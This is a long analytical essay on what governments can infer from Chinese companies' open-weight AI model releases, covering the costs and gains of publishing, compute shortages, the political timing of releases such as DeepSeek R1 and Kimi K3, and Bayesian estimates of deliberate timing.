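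A promise to publish a model can make it harder for a company to keep the model closed. Breaking its promise to release K3's weights, for example, would have annoyed the developers Moonshot was courting. But the promise was evidence only of what Moonshot planned to do with K3, not of what other models it had. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports a looser commitment from Liang Wenfeng, who told investors that DeepSeek was likely to keep its most advanced models open, which means he could close them without breaking his word.

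Reducible costs best explain why a release might show that a stronger model is on the way. A free model attracts developers who build products on it. If the company soon has a better model to sell, some of those developers will become paying customers, and the company will recover part of what it gave up. The release therefore costs less for a company with a better model coming than for one that has no successor to sell.

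Quek also tested whether people find such signals credible. In 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults how likely an invented country was to carry out a threat over disputed territory, after telling them that the threat's cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0, and only a cost of 10 made the threat more credible. With reducible costs, even a cost of 2 did so. A fairly cheap release might likewise impress an official if the company seems likely to earn the money back with a better model. However, the experiment concerned threats of war and surveyed members of the public, so it differs considerably from that situation.

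### What the developer gives up

Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu) published GLM-5.2 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use it commercially without geographic restrictions, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. Z.ai also sells access to the model, which *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Any cloud company can offer the same model for less and owe Z.ai nothing. Some Chinese companies withhold models to avoid losing sales this way. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back at least one of its best.

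How much a developer loses by releasing its weights depends on how well it can compete with other companies that host the model. DeepSeek said in March 2025 that it could in theory earn a profit of 545 percent on the cost of running its models. The newsletter writer Linas notes that this matches the pricing rule in a leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors. *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached at least $400 million by June 2026. So a company can give away its weights and still have a substantial business. The cost of publishing is the additional money DeepSeek would have earned with closed models, which these figures don't show.

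Competitors also learn from a release. Z.ai competes with DeepSeek partly by using DeepSeek's own work: its GLM-5.2 uses a modified version of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computing needed for long inputs. DeepSeek itself built smaller versions of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. A company can use other companies' published work whether or not it publishes its own, so this borrowing reduces the cost of a release only if others would otherwise stop sharing.

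The last major cost is the loss of control over misuse, and the developer bears only part of that cost. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a private laboratory as maximizing its profit minus its share of the harm. If a release did 50 units of harm and the laboratory bore 2 percent, the harm would count for 1 unit in its decision. A company's willingness to publish is therefore weak evidence that it thinks the model is safe.

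The harm to everyone else depends on who could have obtained a similar model another way, such as by theft or distillation. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries would need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders about 1.43 years. On those assumptions, the chance of still having no substitute after a year is 39 percent for an adversary (e^−0.95) and 50 percent for a defender (e^−0.70). A release would then help the average defender more than the average sophisticated adversary. Amateur attackers have few other ways to get a similar model, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

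### What the developer gains

Z.ai's account of why it changed its policy is some of the most useful evidence on why companies publish their models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview that Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, gave to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Li said that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing its model and still earn money from its API and partnerships. Li compared this to enlarging a cake before taking a bite.

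He also said that Z.ai had to publish to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". If he is right, Z.ai could never have made many of the American sales it seems to give up by publishing. An American company with the same model would give up much more. A government that sees a Chinese company publish should therefore ask whether other Chinese companies would have done so in its place, not whether OpenAI would have.

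The gains in adoption are large. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Luong wrote the paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen.

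Fame probably helps with recruitment as well, because engineers who have used a company's models know what they would be joining. Li told AI Proem, in *First Chinese LLM to IPO*, that his company was already very well known among open-source developers when it still used the name of its founders' university laboratory. But the evidence on hiring is much thinner than the evidence on downloads. There is better evidence that openness does not put off investors. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round in May 2026, with 40 percent coming from Liang himself, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026). The other 30 billion came from people who knew that the company gave its main product away.

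Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware and software to a popular model without the developer's help. Cheung and Wang report Liang's view that Chinese products are quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. He also says in the same transcript that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Better software for these chips benefits Huawei and the Chinese government first, and DeepSeek later if it ends up with a real alternative to Nvidia.

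### Too few chips to serve the customers

A company that lacks the computing power to serve more customers loses little if those customers use its model through another host. China's shortage of computing power is therefore a possible motive for releasing models openly, and there is a good deal of evidence for the shortage. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion. The largest known American training run of that year, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computing as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

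Liang described the gap even more starkly, telling investors that China had 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to a leaked transcript. *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (Trivium China, 2026) dates the leak to 23 July, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that, within days of the remarks going viral, the company told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round. The 5 percent figure deserves caution because a founder raising money has some reason to emphasize what he lacks. But Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has also said that the gap with American models may not have narrowed.

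Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions shows how the shortage affects one company. On 19 July 2026, Moonshot said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and were close to the limit of its capacity, in a statement reprinted by 杨 (2026) in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*. It stopped selling new consumer subscriptions, reserved its existing capacity for current subscribers, and promised to reopen in stages as new machines arrived. It also planned to sell its coding service separately, to match subscriptions more closely to computing power. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models.

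An analyst at the research firm Omdia offered a milder explanation in AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). He agreed that Moonshot had too few chips for the surge, but thought the main reason was probably that it had underestimated demand for K3. A company can correct a bad forecast in weeks if it can rent more machines, while a shortage caused by export controls would last much longer. Either way, Moonshot was turning customers away in the week before it published the weights, so other hosts were unlikely to take many sales that it could have made itself then.

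The pause did not cause the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was already saying on 17 July that he was surprised Beijing would allow it. But Moonshot presumably knew roughly how many chips it had when it made its plans. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing a model lets its developer use computing capacity that other companies have paid for. He thinks limited computing capacity makes openness more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

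American releases support that qualification. Meta published Llama in 2023, and Google and OpenAI now publish open-weight models too, although all three have far more computing power than Moonshot. But Google and OpenAI keep their most capable models closed, so a shortage of chips may better explain why Chinese companies publish their best models than why companies publish models at all. Luong considers it an open question whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity.

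### One release, two opposite conclusions

The conclusion a government can draw from a release depends on why releasing costs some laboratories more than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release brings any laboratory 6 units of benefit, and costs it 4 units if it has a successor model ready and 9 if it does not. As in the earlier example of strong and weak laboratories, only one type publishes, here the one with a successor, so a government that sees a release can conclude that a successor exists.

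Now suppose that the cost depends on chips instead. Publishing costs a laboratory 2 units if it is short of computing power, because it could not have served the customers it loses anyway, and 9 units if it has plenty. A laboratory that is short of chips would make a net gain of 4 units by publishing, while one with plenty would lose 3, so the same release now indicates a chip shortage. An official who assumed the earlier costs would report that the foreign laboratory is stronger than it looks, and one who assumed these costs would report that the export controls are working. Both would have reasoned correctly from their assumptions.

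In practice both circumstances may matter. If either is enough to make publishing cheap, and a laboratory in both pays the lower cost, there are four cases:

| Laboratory | Cost of release | Net gain | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor ready, short of chips | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Successor ready, plenty of chips | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| No successor, short of chips | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| No successor, plenty of chips | 9 | −3 | No |

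If the four cases are equally likely beforehand, a release raises the probability of a successor from one half to two thirds, and raises the probability of a shortage by the same amount. If the government then learns from another source that the laboratory is short of chips, only two cases remain, one with a successor and one without. The probability of a successor falls back to one half, and the release is no longer evidence of a successor because the shortage explains it. If the government learns instead that the laboratory has plenty of chips, it can be certain of a successor.

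The subscription pause was this kind of outside information about Moonshot. It weakened any case for treating K3's release as a sign that Moonshot had a better model in reserve. Even if Moonshot released a stronger model a few months later, that would not prove it had one ready in July, since it could have trained the model in the meantime. An even chance of a better model in reserve may also be too high an estimate for a laboratory that is short of chips, because the shortage slows training too. A government that wants to learn about reserve models from a release should therefore first find out how much computing power the developer has.

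### Can a profitable act be credible?

The argument that a release is credible evidence of strength needs four premises:

1. Publishing costs the developer something that it would keep by staying closed.
2. Publishing costs a strong developer less than a weak one.
3. The other benefits of publishing are too small to persuade a weak developer to publish anyway.
4. The rival government knows enough about these costs and benefits to rely on the difference.

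Publishing a model fairly clearly costs its developer something, since companies with a successful paid service are reluctant to do it, but it is much less clear that strong developers lose less by publishing. A developer that has a successor loses less by giving away its current model. However, the developer of the best model has the most to lose, because customers will pay the most for it and cannot get its equal elsewhere. A company in third or fourth place gives up less and needs attention more. If this effect outweighs the advantage of having a successor, publishing a flagship model is a sign that its developer is behind. OpenAI and Google publish some models but not their best, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the argument that publishing signals strength.

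The most serious objection is to the premise about other benefits. If a release is profitable, hidden strength isn't needed to explain it. In the example above, raising the benefit of a release from 6 units to 10 would make it worthwhile even for a laboratory with no successor and plenty of chips. All four types would then publish, and a government would learn nothing from the release. Li's account of Z.ai's decision describes a company in roughly this position, and Liang told investors that open release and making money are compatible. Luong finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and they differ a good deal in strength. If 90 percent of strong laboratories and 80 percent of weak ones publish, a release raises the probability that a laboratory is strong from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

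This objection seems right for Chinese start-ups. It is weaker for a company that publishes a model clearly against its own commercial interest, but outsiders seldom know enough to identify such a case. The 2026 leak was unusual because it gave them an account, though a disputed one, of how a leading Chinese laboratory sets its prices.

A defender of the argument can reply that the state bears some of the costs. Z.ai's API revenue does not compensate the Chinese government for foreign armed forces and criminals gaining a capable model, or for losing the power to cut off their access. Some Chinese scholars take these risks seriously. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed security assessments for frontier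 models and, in principle, no open release of the most sensitive technology. If a government understands these risks and still allows a release, doing so is costly for the government even when the company makes money.

This reply shifts the inference from the company to the government, since a cost to the state cannot show that the company has a better model. It might show that the government is confident that its rivals will gain little from the weights, or that it values the spread of Chinese technology enough to accept the risk. But it can show either only if a different kind of government would have refused to accept the cost, and the Chinese government gets a lot in return. Its ministries, banks and armed forces can run published models offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier who could cut them off. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing changes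 little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. If he is right, a cautious government and a reckless one would both have allowed publication.

Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills for AI by as much as half, according to Luong. To the extent that this support makes it cheaper to give models away, a release is weaker evidence of the company's strength and somewhat stronger evidence of what officials are willing to pay for. But the provinces offer the support for AI computing in general, so it is weak evidence that they value openness in particular. Even a large and deliberate sacrifice by the state would not establish that its aims are harmless, because, as Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating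 Restraint*, an aggressive state would also make sacrifices to look restrained.

The cost to the state probably grows with the model's capability. China's Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, which suggests that officials no longer regard every release as harmless. When R1 came out, few people in any government had thought about whether to stop such a release, so Washington could learn very little from Beijing's failure to stop it. If Beijing reviewed a much more dangerous model and then let its developer publish it, Washington would have better reason to think Beijing had allowed the release deliberately.

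## Whether releases are timed for political effect

A developer that loses little by giving a model away may still time the release for political effect. DeepSeek published R1 on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and several American analysts concluded that the company or the Chinese government had picked the date to embarrass Washington. If a rival state could establish this, it would learn something about the aims of whoever chose the date.

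It is hard to tell from outside whether a company timed a release for political effect or the date was a coincidence. A company can time a release to an event only if it knows about the event in advance and could publish at another time. A date that breaks with the company's usual schedule is more suspicious than one that fits it, especially if the company held back a finished model or rushed out an unfinished one. Coincidence is more likely if competitors with no interest in the event also published that week. The best evidence would be a message or a witness explaining why the company chose that day, but outsiders almost never get this.

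Companies also choose release dates for reasons unrelated to politics. They plan launches around trade fairs, holidays and their rivals' launches, when customers and journalists are paying attention. So an analyst who has shown that the timing was deliberate still has to work out which audience the company had in mind.

### The Huawei precedent

Analysts who suspect political timing often cite the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei began selling on 29 August 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was in China. Raimondo's department enforces the export controls that had cut Huawei off from advanced chips. Fortune (2023) reported that a teardown of the phone revealed a 7-nanometre processor made in China, and described the overlap with her visit as a coincidence. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* explains that security officials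 cared about the phone because it brought Huawei back into the 5G market after years of tightening controls. Like published model weights, the phone was hard evidence, since anyone could buy one and open it.

Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, called Huawei's launch of the phone an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo", and ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) agrees. The way Huawei began sales supports this view. Asia Business Daily's *China's Huawei 'Surprise Launch' Smartphone* reports that the company started taking orders in its online store without any announcement, although Global Voices (2023) dates the formal launch to 25 September. If Huawei had wanted only a well-prepared launch, it could have waited four weeks. The phone also suited a snub to Raimondo unusually well, because it cast doubt on the export controls that her department enforces.

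According to Asia Business Daily's *The Gong Launched by Huawei*, Huawei gave another reason for the date, saying that 29 August marked the shipment of 100 million Mate phones. The company said it had not advertised the launch because it couldn't predict when it would reach that number. Outsiders cannot check this because only Huawei could count the shipments. Asked about reports that the timing had upset Raimondo, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said Huawei had decided for itself when to launch, as Verdict reports. Both statements could be true even if Huawei had set out to embarrass her. The date was probably deliberate, but public evidence doesn't show whether the company or the government chose it.

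An editorial in the state-owned *Global Times* pointed out the overlap the day after the launch, and social media users in China jokingly cast Raimondo as the phone's spokesperson. They could have reacted the same way to a coincidence, so their reaction is not evidence of planning.

Huawei's phone launch is only a limited guide to the timing of DeepSeek's release. Huawei had been in open conflict with the US government for years, while DeepSeek in January 2025 was a start-up that had "flown under the radar domestically", according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*. Huawei has also launched many other phones, and analysts remember this launch partly because of its timing.

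### From R1-Lite to R1

DeepSeek first showed its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, two months before it published R1. It put a preview called R1-Lite online and said open-source models were "coming soon" (DeepSeek, 2024). It did not announce a date, as The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted at the time.

The weights of V3, the base model for R1, appeared on 25 December without explanation. DeepSeek published the announcement and technical report the next day, according to Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (2024). DeepSeek wrote in the report that it had distilled reasoning ability into V3 from its "DeepSeek-R1 series of models". Some version of R1 therefore existed by December, so DeepSeek may have had several weeks in which it could choose when to publish R1. But the December version may have needed more work, and nobody outside the company knows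 when the final one was ready.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, Liang Wenfeng had the company publish it around noon and then left for a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. Noon in Beijing is 11 p.m. the previous day in Washington, so by this account R1 came out about 13 hours before Trump was sworn in.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, was one of nine people who spoke at a meeting where China's premier collected comments on the draft of his annual report on the government's work. Liang had kept an extremely low profile until then, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek?* (2025). Officials presumably invited him some time beforehand, so they must have known about DeepSeek before R1 made it famous. The company and the government therefore had at least one occasion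 to discuss the release.

The meeting is weak evidence that the release was timed for political effect. Its participants, including bankers and a gymnast, were there to discuss a draft report, which would be an unlikely setting for planning a campaign against export controls. Such meetings are also a regular January event. China's State Council describes one on 15 January 2020, under the previous premier, and Xinhua's *Chinese premier solicits opinions on draft gov't work report* (2024) describes another on 23 January 2024. In January 2026 the speakers included the founder of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*.

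The meeting also suggests a different motive: Liang may have chosen 20 January so that he would have a new model published when he met the premier. In that case he chose the date deliberately, but for an audience in Beijing and not because of the American inauguration.

### The case for political timing

Gregory Allen, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, made the best-known argument for political timing a week after DeepSeek released R1. O'Brien (2025), in *What is DeepSeek?*, quotes him accepting that the technical innovation was real but saying that "the timing of the release is political in nature". Allen compared R1 with Huawei's phone and said that an important goal of China's foreign policy was to show that American export controls were futile or counterproductive.

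Jack Burnham took a similar view in *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security. He wrote that the release in Trump's first week looked like "a calculated move" to shake confidence in American leadership in AI and raise doubts about the controls. The controls are a plausible target because the Biden administration had announced two more sets of chip rules in the week before it left office, and the new administration had to decide whether to keep them.

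Neither Allen nor Burnham offers evidence beyond the date and the motive. If discrediting export controls is a standing goal of Chinese policy, it was as much a goal in November or March as in January, so it can't explain why DeepSeek chose that week, and the argument for political timing rests on the inauguration alone.

DeepSeek also made poor political use of the claims that cast the most doubt on the export controls, which were that it had trained V3 for $5.6 million and on only 2,048 H800 chips. It published both on 26 December, when few American officials were at work. DeepSeek's (2025) announcement of R1 lists the model's performance, its permissive licence, six smaller models and the prices, but does not mention export controls, chips or the cost of training. A company trying to influence the new president's trade policy would probably have mentioned the chips first.

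Inauguration day was not an obvious choice for publicity either, because American news organizations had a bigger story to cover. Trump signed an order that day to "identify and eliminate loopholes in existing export controls", but DeepSeek's model, released 13 hours before he took office, could hardly have changed its text. The market panic came a week later, after DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store, which no one planning the release could have counted on.

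Allen's April 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, did not repeat the claim about timing. He attributed the heavy press coverage of R1 partly to the model's Chinese origin and partly to its display of its reasoning, which free users had not seen before. He evidently didn't need the inauguration to explain the attention, though leaving out the claim does not amount to retracting it.

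### Holidays and the release record

The main alternative to a political explanation for R1's release date is the Lunar New Year, which fell nine days later, on 29 January 2025. China usually stops work for at least a week for the holiday, and many Chinese companies published models in the weeks before it. Zheng (2025), in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*, reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K1.5 little more than an hour after R1. On the same day, MiniMax added audio functions to its video service, and ByteDance introduced a voice model that can act as an English teacher. Tencent followed on 21 January with a model that turns pictures into 3D objects.

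A government could in principle have directed all of these releases, but it would have had little reason to include the English teacher. Competition and the holiday better explain the mix of releases. Moonshot may have rushed to release K1.5 because it had seen R1.

The rush happened again a year later, when there was no inauguration. Open Source For You's *Festival-Timed AI Releases Push China's Open Source Models Into The Fast Lane* (2026) describes companies speeding up launches before the 2026 holiday because people have time to try new products during the break. Z.ai was preparing GLM-5 and MiniMax was preparing M2.2, while Alibaba and Moonshot had already released new models.

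DeepSeek itself does not follow the holiday every year. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows no new model between 1 December 2025 and 24 April 2026. The log gives 20 dates on which the company released or updated models between May 2024 and October 2026, an average of one every six and a half weeks. R1 followed V3 by 25 days, and seven of the 19 gaps in the log are at least that short. So nothing about the interval suggests that DeepSeek held R1 back or rushed it out. (The log covers the company's API, so it leaves out R1-Lite and can differ by a day or so from the date of the weights.)

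Patterns are easy to find in such a list. DeepSeek released three models shortly before major Chinese holidays: R1, V3.2-Exp (two days before National Day in 2025) and V4 (a week before May Day in 2026). These matches are weak support for the commercial explanation, because the list has 17 other dates and China has several holidays a year. Anyone who dismisses the inauguration as a coincidence has the same reason to doubt them.

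### How much the date should change an estimate

The dispute is easier to judge with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose an official who knows nothing yet about R1's date thinks there is a 20 percent chance that DeepSeek will time the release for the inauguration. If it does, it has an 80 percent chance of publishing within that week, since development can overrun. If it doesn't, the chance is 20 percent. That last figure is about right if DeepSeek was equally likely to publish on any of the 35 days from V3's announcement on 26 December to the Lunar New Year on 29 January, because seven days are a fifth of 35. After seeing R1 come out in inauguration week, the official should put the chance of deliberate timing at 50 percent:

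0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

The date is therefore evidence, but it leaves the question open. The answer also depends on the starting estimate. An official who began at 5 percent would end at 17 percent, while one who began at 50 percent would end at 80, so the gap between them would grow from 45 percentage points to 63. Looking at the date would not settle the disagreement between people who already saw DeepSeek as an arm of the Chinese government and people who saw it as an ordinary company.

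The Lunar New Year further weakens the evidence of political timing. If companies tend to release models in the last days before the holiday, an ordinary release was more likely to fall in inauguration week than a simple count of days suggests. Raising that chance from 20 to 40 percent lowers the estimated probability that the release was timed for political effect from 50 to 33 percent.

R1's release on inauguration day itself is stronger evidence of political timing than a release on another day that week only if a sender with political aims would have preferred that day. An ordinary release had only a one in 35 chance of falling on it. But if a political sender was equally likely to choose any day that week, the chance of a release on the exact day is one seventh of the chance for the whole week for political and ordinary releases alike, so the ratio between them is still four to one.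 The news was so crowded on 20 January that it is hard to see why such a sender would have preferred it.

The lack of any public evidence of an instruction should lower the estimate only slightly. Governments rarely publish such orders, and a company could choose a date for political effect without receiving one. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that evidence of deliberate timing would have leaked by now. An official at 50 percent who has seen no leak should move down to 47:

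0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

### Choosing the dates afterward

These calculations assume that the official had the inauguration in mind before R1 came out. Most analysts instead start with a release, look for a political event close to it in time, and then ask how likely the match was.

A year has many notable political events, so a release can easily fall near one by chance. If ten dates a year are notable enough to mention, and a release within a seven-day window around any of them counts as a match, the windows cover 70 days, or 19 percent of the year (slightly less if some overlap). A company that chose its release dates at random would match an event with almost one release in five. Over 20 releases, the number in DeepSeek's log, it would average about four matches, and the chance of at least one is above 98 percent. If commentators then discuss only the matches, the company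 will seem to be timing its releases for political effect.

Lim (2025) reports in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* that analysts called the Chinese releases, including R1, "coordinated psyops" meant to counter American announcements, specifically Trump's presentation of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Releases later that week could have been a response to Stargate, but R1 could not, because it came out the day before Trump presented the plan on 21 January.

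Analysts had plenty of events to choose from in the five weeks between V3 and the Lunar New Year:

| Date in January 2025 | Event | Could DeepSeek have planned around it? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The Biden administration issues its AI Diffusion framework, which limits chip exports | Probably not |
| 15 | The Commerce Department announces the Foundry Rule, which limits Chinese access to chip factories abroad | Probably not |
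| 20 | Trump's inauguration | Yes, years ahead |
| 20 | Premier Li's meeting with Liang and others | Yes, once Liang had his invitation |
| 21 | Trump presents Stargate | Probably not |

Allowing three days on either side of each event, a release on any of the 15 days from 10 to 24 January would have fallen near at least one of them. Those days are 43 percent of the 35-day period. If the official would have been equally struck by a match with any of these events, a release not timed for political effect had a 43 percent chance of matching one, and the estimated probability of deliberate timing falls from 50 to 32 percent. Political timing of R1 therefore seems possible but less likely than not.

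The same problem arises with DeepSeek's later V4 model. crypto.news' *DeepSeek Releases V4 on Huawei Chips* notes in its headline that V4 appeared on the same day the White House accused China of stealing American AI. The US government chose when to make that accusation, so if either side timed its move to coincide with the other's, it could as easily have been Washington.

An analyst can avoid much of the risk of picking dates to fit the releases by listing the important dates in advance. CAISI did something similar when it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. A government could list the coming year's summits, elections and scheduled trade decisions, set a fixed window around each, and count how many Chinese releases fall inside. It should also count American releases for comparison, because companies everywhere like to publish before holidays and at conferences. If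 Chinese releases fell inside the windows much more often than those of comparable American companies, that would be much better evidence of political timing than any single coincidence.

### GLM-5.2 and the order against Anthropic

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026. The day before, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the US Commerce Department had issued an order that led Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for 18 days. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, explains that the order barred Anthropic from offering the models to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic responded by suspending them for all users, which the order did not require.

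Z.ai is very unlikely to have planned its launch around this order weeks ahead. Gordon quotes Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group as saying that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. Anthropic disclosed the order on a Friday and Z.ai published on the Saturday, so Z.ai had at most about a day and a half to react. That is too little time to train a frontier model, but a company could bring forward the launch of a finished one or rewrite its publicity.

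Z.ai used the order in its publicity. It posted that it believed in "a different path" at a time when some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable", and added that a handful of rules should not be able to take frontier intelligence away. Its shares rose by more than 30 percent on the Monday, so the message may have helped it commercially as well as politically. Z.ai could have posted much the same message on any of the 18 days that Anthropic's models were offline.

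A rival should draw different conclusions depending on whether a company or government planned the timing of a release or took advantage of lucky timing. If it planned the release around a known event, it had a political aim before the event. Turning a surprise to its advantage shows that it can recognize an opportunity, and which message it thinks will appeal to its audience. Z.ai's post is good evidence that it wanted to present Chinese open models as more dependable than American closed ones, but no evidence that it had planned to undermine American policy.

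It is harder to say whether Z.ai also moved the launch. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance beforehand that it had a finished model and would bring it forward to answer an order like this. If so, it had perhaps a 40 percent chance of publishing the next day. Otherwise, GLM-5.2 was equally likely to come out on any of the 30 days in June. The match then raises the chance of a hurried launch to 57 percent:

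0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1/30) ≈ 0.57

The exact day matters more here than it did for R1, because a company reacting to news wants to publish as soon as it can. But the 40 percent estimate is fair only if the analyst would have chosen that exact day before seeing the release. An analyst who would have counted any launch in the following week as a response to the order should compare how likely hurried and ordinary launches were to fall within that week. If a hurried launch had a 90 percent chance of coming within seven days, and an ordinary one had a 7 in 30 chance, the probability that the launch was hurried is 30 percent.

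Z.ai's choice of a Saturday is slight evidence of haste. Companies seldom launch important models on Saturdays, and only one of the 20 dates in DeepSeek's log falls on a weekend, although Z.ai may have different habits. A message to a hosting company or tester from before 12 June that named the launch date would show that Z.ai had already chosen it. If Z.ai did move the launch, it must have had a finished model waiting, and a rival would want to know how long Chinese companies usually hold finished models before releasing them.

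### Kimi K3 and the Shanghai conference

Moonshot had much more warning of the event that followed its launch. It opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026, and Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day, according to The Wire China. The conference is annual, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that Xi was expected to speak. Moonshot also showed K3 at its own booth there on 17 July, which must have taken some preparation. Moonshot very probably chose the date with the conference in mind.

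This is still only weak evidence of a political aim, because a trade fair is exactly where a company would want to show a new product. Huawei used the same conference to exhibit a new AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose a launch with a political purpose had a 90 percent chance of falling in the days around the conference, and a purely commercial launch had a 60 percent chance. An official who began at 20 percent should then move only to 27:

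0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

Moonshot had other reasons to launch in mid-July. Axios reported that DeepSeek was expected to release an updated model soon, and a company would rather publish before a strong competitor does. According to Fortune's launch report (2026), K3 also appeared a day after Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. An analyst looking for a rivalry between the two countries could have interpreted that timing as political too, even though Thinking Machines had used an earlier Kimi model to help train Inkling.

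Xi's presence makes political timing more plausible than it would be at an ordinary trade fair. A Chinese company might want to give its president a success to celebrate, and officials might want one ready for him. But the audience would then be largely domestic, as it may have been when Liang met the premier on the day of R1's release. A release during a visit by the official who enforces the other side's sanctions would more plausibly be aimed at the rival state.

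Moonshot did not release the weights until 27 July, a week after the conference closed, so during Xi's speech foreign governments could test K3 only through Moonshot's own service. The delay makes more sense if Moonshot wanted publicity and sales than if it wanted to give rival states hard evidence on the day of the speech. For 11 days, no other company could host K3 and undercut Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens.

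When a company announces a model on one date and releases its weights on another, analysts also have two dates to match with events. If the windows around notable dates cover 19 percent of the year, and the company chooses both dates independently and at random, the chance that at least one falls inside a window is 34 percent. An analyst should therefore decide in advance whether to count the announcement or the release of the weights.

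## Releasing one model while keeping a stronger one

A company chooses which model to publish and when. If it keeps a stronger one, a rival government can assess the published model accurately and still underestimate what the company can build. How much the rival should raise its estimate depends on how often developers hold back stronger models, and why.

### Showing a capability or hiding it

Armed forces have faced a similar choice for much longer. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) examined military capabilities that work best while the enemy doesn't know about them. Revealing one may deter a rival or win a concession, but the rival may then find a way to counter it. Green and Long argue that the decision depends on how far the rival could counter the capability and how unique it is, meaning whether the state has other ways to get the same result.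 States have most reason to hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter.

Suppose a navy can track enemy submarines by a noise from their pumps. Revealing the method would be a mistake if the navy had no other way of finding the submarines and the enemy could quieten the pumps within a year. Revealing it would do little harm if the navy had three other methods, or if the enemy would need 20 years to build quieter pumps.

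A rival can counter some of an AI model's abilities more easily than others. It can do nothing to make a foreign model worse at mathematics, but if the model is good at finding software flaws, the rival can use the published weights to find flaws in its own systems and repair them before anyone exploits them. It can also respond to any strong model by learning from it or by tightening export controls, so revealing any ability has some disadvantage for the state that releases the model.

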